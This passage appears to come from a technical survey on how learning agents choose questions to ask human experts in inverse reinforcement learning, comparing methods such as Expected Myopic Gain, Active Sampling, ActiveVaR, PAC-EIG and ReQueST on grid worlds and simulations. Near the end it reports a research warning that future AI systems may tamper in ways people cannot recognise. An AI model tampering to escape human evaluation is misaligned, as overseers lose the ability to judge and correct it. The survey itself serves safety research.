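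The agent may also do better by asking later. On a grid of nine squares, Cohn, Maxim and colleagues let the agent delay asking where an action leads until the answer could affect its next move. The delay raised the average gain from 0.715 to 0.869, because by then the agent knew which danger it was near. Waiting made no difference for questions about rewards, where the agent benefits from knowing the layout before it sets off.

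These faults did little damage in the small test worlds. On the same grid, when the agent had to ask at the start, the myopic question about where an action leads gained nearly twice as much as a random one (0.382) and almost as much as the best single question in hindsight (0.740). Two myopic questions in a row gained 1.17, against 1.25 for the best fixed pair. When the questions were about rewards, two myopic questions gained more than the best fixed pair (2.31 against 2.13) because the agent could use the first answer to choose its second question.

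### Active Sampling

*Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lopes, Melo and Montesano, 2009) had already proposed a way to choose action queries that takes much less computation. The agent asks about the state in which it is most uncertain what the expert would do. Later papers call this method Active Sampling.

To measure this, the agent looks at what the best policy would do in state *s* under each candidate reward function. Usually that policy takes a given action with probability 1 or 0, but where several actions are equally good, it divides its choices among them. The agent therefore cuts the range from 0 to 1 into K equal intervals. For each action *a*, it adds up the probabilities of the reward functions whose best policy falls in the k-th interval, and calls the total μ_sa(k). It then averages the entropy over the actions:

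H(s) = −(1/|A|) × Σ_a Σ_k μ_sa(k) log μ_sa(k)

where |A| is the number of actions. If all the candidates agree on what to do in a state, H is zero, and there is no reason to ask about it. That is why Lopes and colleagues look at uncertainty about actions and not about rewards. An agent can be very unsure of the reward function in a state where every candidate recommends the same move.

One example of the method uses a line of 21 points, on which the agent has to find the highest point of a curve. At each point, the expert's answer is a step left or right, towards the peak. At first, the agent had seen only the expert's steps near the two ends. It then asked about the points 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, which narrowed the peak down to between 0.1 and 0.2, much as repeatedly halving the range would. The true peak was at 0.15.

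Active Sampling needed about a third as many answers as random questioning to reach the same error on a grid of 225 squares with one goal in an unknown place. It had no clear advantage on a grid of 100 squares where every square had its own separate reward, because the agent's beliefs about different squares were unconnected and each answer helped only with the square it was about. The same limit applies to Expected Myopic Gain. Choosing questions well helps most when the designer has good reason to think that the expert's wishes follow a pattern across states.

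Active Sampling ignores how likely the agent is to reach a state and how serious a mistake there would be. In the two-route example, it would have the robot ask about the charging point before the workshop.

Cohn proves in his thesis that reducing uncertainty of this kind does at least push down a ceiling on the agent's expected loss. The loss is at most

(1 − e^(−H_max)) × N × (V_max − V_min)

where H_max is the greatest uncertainty about the right action in any state, N is the number of candidate reward functions, and V_max and V_min are the highest and lowest possible values. The loss therefore falls to zero when the agent is certain of the right action everywhere. Before that point, the ceiling is very loose. With 1,000 candidates, it is higher than the largest loss that could possibly occur unless H_max is below about 0.001. Later criteria, such as the one that Bajgar and colleagues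 use in their proofs, tie the agent's uncertainty more closely to its own mistakes.

### The tests of 2011

Cohn and colleagues compared the two methods in two simulated tasks, with a program as the expert. In each trial, they drew the true reward function at random from the agent's own list of candidates. That is a favourable setting for any Bayesian method, because the true reward function is always on the list, whereas a real operator may want something that the designer left out.

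One task, Puddle World, is a 21-by-21 grid with 441 states. The agent starts in a corner and can move in four directions. The grid has two centres, each of which either adds reward, like a goal, or subtracts it, like a puddle, and the effect fades with distance. Each centre can be in any of 25 places and of either kind, so there are 2,500 possible reward functions. The agent asked up to five questions, and the experimenters measured its regret after each one. They repeated the test with four discount factors.

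| Discount factor | Worth today of a reward ten steps away | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Almost nothing | Expected Myopic Gain was clearly better throughout, and Active Sampling did about as well as random questions |
| 0.9 | 35% | Expected Myopic Gain was better on questions 2 to 4 |
| 0.99 | 90% | The two were close, and Active Sampling was better on questions 4 and 5 |
| 0.999 | 99% | Expected Myopic Gain was better again |

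Expected Myopic Gain had the lowest regret after the first question at every discount factor, as the theory predicts. At a discount factor of 0.2, only the squares near the start matter, and it asked about those, while Active Sampling spread its questions over the whole grid. The researchers expected Expected Myopic Gain's advantage to shrink steadily as the discount factor rose, and were surprised when it returned at 0.999. They found that the method was asking about the area around the goal, because an agent that discounts future reward so little can collect reward there for so long that brushing past a puddle on the way hardly matters.

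The result at 0.99 comes from choosing questions myopically. Each question was the best single one to ask at the time, but the first four together left the agent worse off than the four that Active Sampling chose.

The other task was driving on a motorway. The agent knew that the operator slightly disliked driving on the hard shoulder. It had to find out how the operator felt about colliding with other cars, tailgating them and trailing behind them, and there were 1,000 possible combinations of these preferences. Other cars moved at random speeds, so the agent could ask about infinitely many traffic situations. Each method had time to examine only a random sample of them and had to pick the best question from that sample. The simulated operator was imperfect here because the program could only approximate the best way to drive. The experimenters set α to 40, which makes an action worth 0.1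 more than another about 55 times as likely to be the operator's answer.

Active Sampling evaluated a question about 200 times faster than Expected Myopic Gain, because it didn't have to work out a new policy for every answer. When the agent had less than about three seconds to choose a single question, Active Sampling found a better one. With more time, Expected Myopic Gain overtook it and kept improving, while Active Sampling did not benefit. The three-second threshold depends on the computers and software of 2011, but the reason for the speed difference still applies.

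The paper's own proposal is a hybrid in which Active Sampling ranks 16 random questions and Expected Myopic Gain evaluates them from the top until time runs out. For a single question, the hybrid did at least as well as either method alone at every time limit. The experimenters then let each method ask up to seven questions, with about two seconds to choose each one. In that time, Active Sampling could consider 400 candidates and Expected Myopic Gain only two. Active Sampling outperformed Expected Myopic Gain, but the hybrid, which passed the best two of 16 candidates to Expected Myopic Gain, outperformed both.

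In the extended abstract, Cohn and colleagues report that Expected Myopic Gain did better choosing among 16 random questions than Active Sampling did choosing among 1,024, so considering more candidates did not make up for Active Sampling's weaker criterion. They conclude that Expected Myopic Gain, which is slower, suits cases where asking each question is burdensome, and that Active Sampling is probably better when asking is easy and computing time is short.

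### A price for each question

Expected Myopic Gain is measured in the same units as reward, so the agent can compare it with the penalty for bothering the operator. Under the 2010 rule, the agent picks the question with the largest gain after subtracting its penalty, and asks it only if the gain is greater than the penalty. If each question carries a penalty of 2 units of reward, the delivery robot should ask a reliable operator about the workshop, where the gain is 2.4, but not an operator who is wrong a tenth of the time, where the gain is 1.52. If the penalty is 0.5, it should ask either operator about the workshop, but neither about the charging point.

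Active Sampling offers no such rule. It measures uncertainty as entropy, and an entropy of 0.97 bits can't be weighed directly against the price of a question because the two are in different units. Cohn and colleagues note that it is unclear how an agent using Active Sampling could decide not to ask at all.

In the 2010 experiments, each further question usually added less than the one before, so at any fixed price, asking more eventually did harm overall, and it did so sooner when the price was higher. But the gains do not always shrink. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* studies how to find the best of several options with a limited number of measurements. It shows that when many options are identical, it is often better to ignore some completely than to measure them all equally, because a little information about each may not change the choice. For the same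 reason, an agent that stops as soon as no single question is worth its price may stop too early. In the example with two rooms, at a price of 0.3 the robot should ask about the first room, and about the second only if the first is fine. This would cost 0.45 on average for a gain of 1, but under the myopic rule the robot would ask nothing.

Someone also has to specify how much of a burden answering a question places on the operator. In *Selective Acquisition of Operator Knowledge for Safer Semi-Autonomous Robot Operations*, Durfee and Karmol (2024) combine Expected Myopic Gain with a model of this burden, so that a robot can judge whether a question, such as how risky a movement is near pedestrians, justifies an interruption. They tested this only in simple simulations.

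*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to language-model agents. The agent estimates the probability of each thing the user might want, simulates the possible replies to a question, and asks only if the expected improvement exceeds a fixed penalty for asking. The paper compares this with agents that ask until their confidence passes a threshold. A threshold ignores what is at stake, and in these tests a correct medical diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct guess in a game about animals. Without any tuning, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, the probabilities are the language model's own estimates, and a wrong estimate of what the user wants gives a wrong value for the question.

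*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to planning household chores for users with unstated preferences. Its agent satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. An agent trained specially to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. A language model played the user here too. In a separate question-answering test, the user could correct the agent after it acted, and the agent often calculated that asking first had no advantage over acting and waiting to be corrected.

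Without such an explicit calculation, language models are poor at telling which questions matter. Tang and colleagues gave four leading models 43 planning tasks in which a simulated operator withheld facts. Some of these facts would change the best plan, while others sounded just as important but made no difference. The models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that didn't.

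## Why not simply ask where the agent is most uncertain?

An agent needs a lot of computing time to work out how much a question would increase its reward, so many methods, such as Active Sampling, instead ask wherever the agent is most uncertain. This fails if the expert's answer can't reduce the uncertainty or wouldn't change how the agent acts.

### Uncertainty that no answer can remove

Suppose a corridor ends in two doors, and a robot can ask its operator which one to take. The robot thinks the operator is equally likely to choose either. If both doors lead to the same room, the operator chooses on a whim, and the answer doesn't help the robot predict the operator's next choice. But if only one door leads to the right room, the robot can learn which one from a single answer. The robot starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer in both cases.

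Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if more data can reduce it and aleatoric otherwise. Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling*, conjectured that epistemic uncertainty better indicates which questions are useful, and their experiments gave promising results.

For an agent that infers a reward function *r* from the expert's answer *A*, the two kinds add up exactly:

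H(A) = I(A; r) + E[H(A | r)]

H(A) is the entropy of the answer under the agent's current beliefs. The mutual information I(A; r) is how many bits the agent expects to learn about the reward function from the answer. E[H(A | r)] is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain, on average, if the agent knew the reward function.

| The two doors | Total uncertainty about the answer | Part that an answer can remove | Part that remains |
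|---|---|---|---|
| Both lead to the same room | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| One is right, and the operator always names it | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| One is right, and the operator names it 90% of the time | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits |

An agent that looks only at the total would rate all three questions equally.

Separating the two kinds of uncertainty is also useful for deciding what to do when asking doesn't help. According to *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on measuring both kinds, collecting more labelled examples is more promising when most of the uncertainty is epistemic, and measuring more about each example is more promising when most of it is aleatoric. For example, if an operator's answers vary because a photograph doesn't show whether a jug is full, a weight sensor in the gripper would help the robot more than another hundred answers.

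### A choice the agent has already got right

Bajgar and colleagues construct a case in which an agent asks about the wrong one of two decisions. In decision 1, the left action is worth 5 or 7 with equal probability, and the right action is worth 1. In decision 2, each action is worth 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1, independently of the other. The expert chooses using the noisy formula that Cohn and colleagues used, with α = 2.

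| | Decision 1 | Decision 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best action | Left, for certain | Unknown |
| Entropy over the expert's action probabilities | 1 bit | 0.86 bits |
| Expected loss if the agent doesn't ask | 0 | 0.09 |

In decision 1, the agent doesn't know whether the expert would go left with probability 0.9997 or 0.999994. The two possibilities are equally likely, so they count as one bit of uncertainty, however close together they are. The agent therefore asks about decision 1, although no answer could change what it does there.

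This example doesn't work against the usual form of Active Sampling, although Bajgar and colleagues present it as a failure of that method. If the agent looks at the best policy for each candidate reward function, going left is best under all of them and the entropy is zero. Even if it uses the noisy probabilities, sorting them into ten intervals, as Bajgar and colleagues did in their experiments, puts both in the top interval. The problem returns when the probabilities are further apart. If left were better by either 0.5 or 2, the expert would choose it 73% or 98% of the time, and the agent would count as uncertain even though it would go left in either case.

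### The jail

In 2023, Sehee Kweon and colleagues proposed a rule for requesting whole demonstrations. The agent predicts the trajectory the expert would follow from each possible starting state, adds up the entropy of the expert's action at every step, and picks the starting state with the highest total.

Bajgar and colleagues tested this rule on a grid of 36 squares with a goal worth 100. The agent knew where the mud, water and lava were but not how bad each was. One corner was a "jail", a square with a negative reward and no exit. The expert had five actions, and in the jail all of them had the same result, so it chose among them at random. That gives an entropy of 2.32 bits, the most that five actions allow. A demonstration that starts in the jail stays there, so it has the maximum entropy at every step.

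The agent therefore requested a demonstration starting from the jail every time and learned nothing about mud, water or lava. Agents that chose their requests by expected information gain, described below, found the best policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs.

The jail is a deliberate counterexample, so it doesn't show how often the rule fails elsewhere. On an 8-by-8 grid with random rewards and no jail, the rule worked at first, but the agent made little progress after about 50 questions. It kept asking about states where several actions were almost equally good. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024) reports a milder version of the problem when the agent asked where it was most uncertain about the values of actions. On the jail grid, this method did better than random questions at first but later did worse, because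 the agent kept returning to states whose uncertainty no demonstration could reduce.

### Asking where the policy could do worst

A person shows a robot how to put a vase in the middle of a table. The person may want the vase in the middle, or anywhere on the table, or above a particular cup. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this example to argue that a robot should ask where its own policy might turn out badly wrong. Their method, ActiveVaR, borrows a measure from finance called value at risk:

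1. Draw many reward functions from the agent's current beliefs.
2. Find the best policy for the most probable reward function.
3. For each state, compute the regret of following that policy from there, once under each sampled reward function.
4. Sort these regrets and take the 95th percentile, which is the state's value at risk.
5. Ask about the state with the highest value at risk.

The agent stops asking when the highest value at risk falls below a limit. The designer can set the limit as a percentage, for example by requiring that the policy be very likely to earn at least 95% of what the best policy would.

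On one grid, every route from the rightmost squares crosses a blue square, so learning how bad blue is wouldn't improve the agent's route from there. After one question near a blue square, ActiveVaR asked near a yellow one, while Active Sampling asked near blue again. ActiveVaR also had lower regret than Active Sampling on 8-by-8 grids with 48 features. On a grid where few squares were informative, random questioning needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst-case regret below 0.01.

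ActiveVaR has a weakness, which Bajgar and colleagues illustrate with two junctions. At the first, one route is worth 2 and the other −2, and both lead to the second, where one route is worth 10 and the other −10. The agent knows these numbers but not which route is which. If γ is 0.9 and the reward at the starting junction is not discounted, an agent that starts at the first junction and guesses wrong at both loses 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22. An agent that starts at the second can lose at most 20. ActiveVaR therefore asks about the first junction, even though the choice there accounts for only 4 of the 22.

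| | Value at risk | Expected regret after asking here |
|---|---|---|
| First junction | 22 | 9.5 |
| Second junction | 20 | 1 |

If the agent is equally likely to start at either junction, its expected regret before asking is 10.5. Asking about the first junction barely reduces that, because most of the 22 comes from a choice the agent makes later. Measuring immediate regret solves this problem. Immediate regret is what the agent loses through its choice in one state if it acts perfectly afterwards, and it is 4 at the first junction and 20 at the second. Bajgar and colleagues still consider ActiveVaR a strong method, and it did well in their tests.

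### Asking what would reveal most about the reward

Another approach is to use only the part of the uncertainty that an answer can remove. Bajgar and colleagues call their version Reward-EIG, for expected information gain. A formula that scores possible questions in this way is called an acquisition function, and theirs is

Reward-EIG(s₀) = I(τ; r | s₀, D) = E[log p(τ | r, s₀) − log p(τ | s₀, D)]

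where τ is the demonstration that the expert would give from starting state s₀, and D is everything the expert has shown so far. To estimate it, the agent draws reward functions from its beliefs and simulates the demonstrations that a noisy expert would give under each. It then compares how probable each demonstration is under the reward function that produced it with how probable it is on average over all of them. A demonstration from the jail is equally probable under every reward function, so the two logarithms cancel and the score is zero.

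An agent that uses this score can still waste questions, because the score counts all information about the reward, including information the agent can't use. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that has four steps in which to gather food and can ask a person to rate each item. Both of its plausible routes pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so only the ratings of the apple and the corn can affect its choice. It needs to ask only two questions, whereas an agent trying to learn the whole reward function asks four.

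Their own method finds the two plausible policies whose difference in value is most uncertain, then asks the question that would reveal the most about that difference. They tested it on a simulated swimming robot that had to stop at a certain point in a corridor. A program answered the questions by rating short clips of movement. After 20 questions, the robot's regret was 2.4 with this method. It was 13.3 when questions were chosen to reveal information about the reward in general, which was no better than the 11.8 from random questions.

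### PAC-EIG: asking whether each action is right

The agent aims for low regret, but Bajgar and colleagues show that asking for information about the regret itself can fail completely. Suppose action A is worth 0, while one of B and C is worth 50 and the other −100, and the agent doesn't know which. B and C are each worth −25 on average, so the agent chooses A. Its regret is then exactly 50 either way. Because the agent already knows its regret, it would never ask, even though one truthful answer would gain it 50.

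Their solution, PAC-EIG, divides the regret by state and by action. For every alternative action *a* in state *s*, it considers

R(s, a) = max{0, Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, π(s))}

which is how much better *a* would be than the action the policy takes, π(s). In the example, B is either 50 better than A or no better at all, so the agent does have something to learn.

The letters PAC stand for "probably approximately correct". The designer chooses ε, a level of regret to stay below, and δ, the acceptable probability of failing to do so. A policy is (ε, δ)-PAC if

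P(regret ≥ ε) ≤ δ

The agent then labels its action in each state by comparison with every alternative:

- "correct" if R(s, a) = 0
- "approximately correct" if R(s, a) is above 0 but below (1 − γ)ε
- "not correct" if R(s, a) is (1 − γ)ε or more

The threshold is (1 − γ)ε because a loss of that size at every step adds up to (1 − γ)ε × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε. If E stands for the full list of labels, the acquisition function is

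PAC-EIG(s₀) = I(τ; E | s₀, D)

An agent using PAC-EIG therefore requests the demonstration that it expects to reveal most about which of its actions are right. While it is still requesting demonstrations, it assumes a policy that takes the action most likely to be best in each state. This can be a poor policy to run. In the example, A is certainly not the best action, so the policy would choose B or C and lose 25 on average.

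### How many questions are enough?

Bajgar and colleagues prove that PAC-EIG eventually produces a PAC policy. The argument has three steps:

1. If no policy is PAC yet, then in at least one state the agent's action has a probability of δ/|S| or more of being "not correct", where |S| is the number of states.
2. The action also has a reasonable chance of being the best one. A noisy expert would behave differently in the two cases, so the agent can expect to learn at least a certain minimum from an answer about that state.
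3. The agent's total uncertainty about the labels is finite, so it can gain that minimum only a limited number of times.

If |A| is the number of actions and the logarithm is natural, the expected number of questions is at most

4 log(3) × |A|³ (|A| − 1)⁴ |S|² / (δ (1 − e^(−α(1−γ)ε))²)

Doubling the number of states quadruples this limit, and halving a small ε roughly quadruples it too. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the agent knows how its actions change the world, and that the expert follows the noisy formula with an α the agent knows. The probability in the guarantee is also the agent's own, so the agent can be confident and wrong if the designer's prior leaves out what the expert really wants.

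The limit on the number of questions is far too high to use for planning. For the authors' 10-by-10 grid, with ε and δ both set to 0.1, it comes to about 9 trillion, while a variant of the method needed about 50. The proof does establish that the agent can't get stuck forever on an uninformative state, as it did in the jail.

The paper describes this as the first such guarantee for an expert who makes mistakes, but Melo and Lopes (2013) had proved a similar result in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their result limits the number of questions for a noisy expert and a finite list of candidate reward functions. This limit grows only with the logarithm of the length of the list, but it requires the candidates to be related in a particular way. The 2025 result applies to any prior, and its goal is a good enough policy instead of the exact reward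 function.

### Results on grids and beyond

On the 10-by-10 grid, every square had its own random reward, but much of the grid hardly mattered because the agent always started from one of two squares. The best method was the variant of PAC-EIG that multiplies the immediate regret in each state by the discounted number of visits the current policy makes there. Summed over all states, these products equal the policy's total regret. By question 50, the variant had zero regret and a policy that met the PAC condition.

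Without the weighting, PAC-EIG did only about as well as Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR. Its advantage therefore came from the weighting, which kept the agent from asking about squares it would rarely visit.

On the 8-by-8 grid, where the agent could start anywhere, the differences between PAC-EIG, Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR largely disappeared. All three beat the older entropy rules, both at learning the reward and at reducing regret. When every state matters, what the agent learns about the reward is usually also useful for acting.

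*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) moved beyond grids to Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The agent began with one demonstration and then chose where the next ones should start. Both Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR clearly beat random choices. The experiment did not include PAC-EIG. The agent chose from 100 states taken from the expert's own runs, so the experiment did not test questions about situations the expert never reaches.

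The same paper shows how much these methods depend on accurate estimates of uncertainty. On the grids, an older way of estimating the agent's beliefs was overconfident, and its 90% ranges contained the true reward only 52% of the time. An agent using it stopped improving after 10 questions. With the new way, the ranges contained the true reward 90% of the time, and the agent learned nearly as well as with a much slower reference method.

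Large models have had this problem too. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) used disagreement among several copies of a reward model to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Choosing examples by this estimate did not significantly improve results on real human data. Tests on artificial data suggested that this was because the copies' disagreement was only weakly related to their errors.

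### Is it always better to ask by regret?

Once an agent knows that one action is better than another in some state, it needs no more information there to act well. It may still not know how much better the action is, so an agent trying to learn the reward would keep asking. Someone who uses inverse reinforcement learning to study what motivates a mouse in a maze, for example, needs the reward rather than a policy.

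Even when the aim is to act well, choosing questions by regret isn't always best. In tests by Melo and Lopes on small random worlds, their method, which narrows down the list of candidate rewards, identified the right actions slightly more often than Expected Myopic Gain, and the resulting policies performed about equally well. Brown and colleagues also tried a different kind of question, in which the robot acts out a run and a person marks the good and bad parts. With these questions, a method that sought information about the reward reduced regret more per question than ActiveVaR did, but it took 866 seconds to choose each question, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR. On a set of standard simulated robots, Lindner and colleagues' method did better on average than its rivals but worse than random questioning on a few of the robots.

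Asking by regret has its clearest disadvantage when the task may change later. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not be the best way to learn a reward for use in other environments, because it ignores whatever doesn't matter in the current one.

*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) proves a parallel result about agents that explore without an expert. If the reward never changes, an agent that seeks information in general has no better guarantee than one that explores only what matters for that reward. But if an adversary sets each new goal after seeing the agent's data, the narrow agent can keep losing almost as much per attempt as it did at the start, while the losses of a suitably tuned information seeker shrink.

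A designer who knows roughly which tasks will come up can choose something in between. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal et al., 2024) lets the designer specify what the learned reward has to get right, such as the ranking of a set of possible runs. The agent then asks the question that should most increase agreement on this among the reward functions that are still plausible. The runs can come from the place where the robot will work, even if the questions are about a simulator. In the paper's tests, which used comparisons between runs instead of demonstrations, this method did up to 85% better than general information gain at learning rewards that carried over to new settings.

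In the small grid with a hazard on one side of the path, an agent that asks only to reduce its regret when the path is clear has no reason to ask which side the hazard is on. An agent that asks in order to learn the reward would ask, and would then know which side to avoid if an obstacle later blocked the path.

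## Can an answer about a state that never occurs be worth having?

The value of a question depends on how much the expert's answer improves the agent's decisions. An answer can be useful even if the agent never enters the state it asked about, because sometimes the agent avoids that state as a result of the answer.

### A wet floor

A delivery robot can reach the far side of a building by a short route across a wet floor or by a detour. The short route is worth 10 if the expert doesn't mind robots driving on the wet floor and −20 if they do. The robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to the expert not minding. The detour is worth 5 either way. If the robot doesn't ask, the expected value of the short route is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1, so it takes the detour.

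Before it sets off, the robot could ask the expert what they would do at the edge of the wet floor. If the expert answers truthfully, the robot will know what to do there.

| Answer | Probability | Route the robot takes | Value | Does the robot reach the wet floor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 0.7 | Short route | 10 | Yes |
| Turn back | 0.3 | Detour | 5 | No |

The robot now expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5, so the question is worth 3.5. In 30% of cases, the answer keeps the robot from ever reaching the state it asked about.

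Whether those cases add to the question's value depends on what the robot would have done without asking. With these numbers it would have taken the detour anyway, so they add nothing, and the whole gain comes from the answer "cross". But if the robot were 90% sure that the expert didn't mind, it would expect 7 from the short route and take it without asking. Asking would raise that to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5. The whole gain of 2.5 would come from the one case in ten where the expert says to turn back, and in that case the state never occurs.

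With the original numbers, a robot that asks only about states its own policy reaches, as in DAgger, also does badly. Its policy is to take the detour, so it never reaches the wet floor, never asks about it, and keeps earning 5 when it could expect 8.5.

Under the formula for Expected Myopic Gain, an answer about a state that never occurs can be worth having. Cohn and colleagues measure the gain from the agent's current state, and the formula has no term for the probability of reaching the state the agent asks about.

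### A floor in another building

The robot could instead ask about a wet floor in a building it will never enter. If a single weight in the expert's reward function covers wet floors everywhere, the robot learns the same thing it would have learned from the first question. The gain is still 3.5, even though the robot will never reach that state, whatever the expert says.

The expert might, however, worry about wet marble in a lobby and not about wet concrete in a loading bay. Let *q* be the probability that the answer about the other floor matches what the expert wants here. The robot gains 5 when it rightly crosses and loses 25 when it wrongly crosses, so if it crosses whenever it hears "cross", its expected gain is

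0.7q × 5 − 0.3(1 − q) × 25 = 11q − 7.5

| How often the answer carries over | Value of the question |
|---|---|
| Always | 3.5 |
| 90% of the time | 2.4 |
| 80% of the time | 1.3 |
| 50–68% of the time | 0 |

The zeros depend on the robot knowing how far to trust the answer and ignoring it when it is too unreliable. A robot whose designer wrongly assumed a single weight for all floors would cross whenever it heard "cross". If the answer carried over only 60% of the time, this robot would lose 0.9 on average by asking.

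The designer's choice of candidate reward functions determines how much the agent can learn about one state's reward from an answer about another. On the grid with the jail, Bajgar and colleagues used one unknown reward for all the mud squares, one for all the water squares and one for all the lava squares, so when the expert takes a detour to avoid lava in one corner, the agent lowers its estimate for every lava square. If each square had its own unrelated reward, an answer about a square the agent will never visit would be useless.

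### Reading the answer correctly

The agent also has to know what its actions lead to. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent at a junction of four paths, one leading to a treasure and another to a carrot. The expert would rather have the treasure but recommends the path to the carrot, because the treasure is very hard to reach. An agent that knows nothing about the paths could conclude that the expert prefers carrots.

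The delivery robot could make the same mistake. Perhaps the expert answers "turn back" only because they expect this robot to skid on the wet floor. If the robot wrongly believes that its wheels grip well, it will conclude that the expert objects to wet floors in general, and will keep avoiding them after someone fits better tyres.

Lindner and colleagues prove that the error in the inferred reward comes from the agent's mistakes about what the expert would do and about where actions lead. Their agent reduces both kinds of mistake by exploring the environment while it consults the expert. Exploring is a poor solution for dangerous states, because the agent asks about them to avoid visiting them.

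Many recent systems use a learned simulator, or world model, to predict the effects of actions. Yu (2026) warns in the survey *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate predictions alone do not make such a system safe, because errors in the learned dynamics can still lead to unsafe decisions. *When World Models Lie* (2026) addresses a related weakness in safety filters, which are programs that block an agent's dangerous actions. A filter that relies on a world model can let a dangerous action through when the model is wrong.

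Finally, the answer has to reflect what the expert would actually do. Someone looking at a picture of a floor may not notice the water, or may choose a bolder action than they would in the building. The table above also applies here if *q* is how often the expert's answer about an imagined floor matches what they would do at the real one. With these stakes, an expert whose answers match their behaviour two times in three is no help.

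### Learning about harm without causing it

If nobody could answer, the robot could cross the wet floor once and find out from the expert's reaction. The first trip would be worth 1 on average, and each later trip 8.5. Three trips would therefore be worth 1 + 2 × 8.5 = 18, compared with 15 for three detours. A robot that only maximised its reward would choose the experiment, with a 30% chance of doing something the expert strongly objects to. If it could ask first, the three trips would be worth 25.5 on average, and it would avoid that risk.

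Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, built a method around questions about imagined harm. They call it ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". The person doesn't say what they would do, as in an action query, but judges behaviour that the agent has made up:

1. From recorded runs, the agent learns a model of which states are plausible and how actions change them.
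2. It uses the model to invent new runs.
3. The person labels each step of these runs as good, unsafe or neutral, and a group of neural networks learns to predict the labels.
4. The agent repeats steps 2 and 3 until the person is satisfied, then plans its real behaviour with the learned model and the predicted rewards.

Reddy and colleagues wanted to choose the runs by their value of information, but this was too hard to compute, and they did not assume that they knew where the agent would eventually work. Instead, the agent invents four runs in each round: one on which the networks disagree, one that they rate very highly, one that they rate very badly and one unlike anything the person has labelled. The highly rated run can expose mistakes, because the person may see that the behaviour is useless or dangerous. The badly rated run provides examples of harm that would otherwise be rare.

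Each invented run τ maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J(τ) is the score for one of the four aims and p(τ) is how plausible the run is under the learned model. A larger λ makes the runs more realistic, and a smaller one lets the agent invent stranger situations.

The paper illustrates the idea with the trolley problem, in which a driver can divert a runaway train onto another track. One person wants to save as many lives as possible, and another refuses to divert harm onto anybody. They agree if either track is empty, or if fewer people are on the current track than on the other. They disagree only if the other track has people on it, but fewer than the current one, so that is the situation to ask about even though it almost never occurs.

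In the experiments, a program labelled the runs. In one task, the agent had to reach a goal in a square while avoiding a trap. It started in the corner opposite the trap during training and near the trap in the test. ReQueST learned to recognise all of the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods could ask only about states that the agent reached in training. They recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

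Reddy and colleagues designed this task so that an agent would rarely encounter the trap in training, which makes it close to a best case for asking about hypothetical states. Questions about unrealistic states worked less well in a car-racing game, where the training and test situations were alike. There the agent did best when it asked only about runs that were possible under its model. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may find unrealistic scenes hard to interpret and label.

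ReQueST doesn't remove all the danger, because the agent first needs data to train its model. In these experiments the data came mostly from random behaviour, which can lead to unsafe states. The authors point out that the agent can reuse the model for many later tasks, and that safe demonstrations could replace the random behaviour.

### Tests with people

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST with paid contractors in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. The task was to collect three apples in a simulated arena, and in one version the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 person-hours exploring, while trying not to fall, so that the system could learn how the world works. To teach it what people wanted, others then spent 10 person-hours watching invented clips and drawing a curve for each to show how good or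 bad every moment was.

The agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent that learned by ordinary trial and error ate all three, but it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of which contractors caused by accident while exploring. When the researchers discarded every recording that contained a fall and repeated the process, the finished agent was about as safe. It could learn to avoid the edge without recordings of what lay beyond it, because the contractors gave low ratings to clips that came close.

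This works only if there is a region near the danger that people can recognise. Rahtz and colleagues give the counterexample of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where the change from safe to unsafe is almost instantaneous. They suggest recording falls of plastic cups and hoping the model generalises to porcelain. They also warn that future AI systems may find ways of tampering that people can't recognise, in which case showing people the behaviour would not be enough.

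In ReQueST, the user waits while the agent generates each batch of runs. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) presents DROPJ, a method that lets the user create the runs instead. The user drives a car inside a learned simulator for a few minutes, sometimes going off the road or hitting things on purpose. The user then watches pairs of clips, picks the better clip in each pair and says whether the reason was safety. Choices made for safety count for more when the agent learns the reward.

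In tests with real users, this took far less computing than other ways of producing the runs, and the stated reasons could make the car significantly safer, though they sometimes made it slower or less safe in another way. The user can also look for trouble where the agent might miss it. But the user's imagination then limits what the agent learns, whereas ReQueST can find situations the user would never have thought to try.

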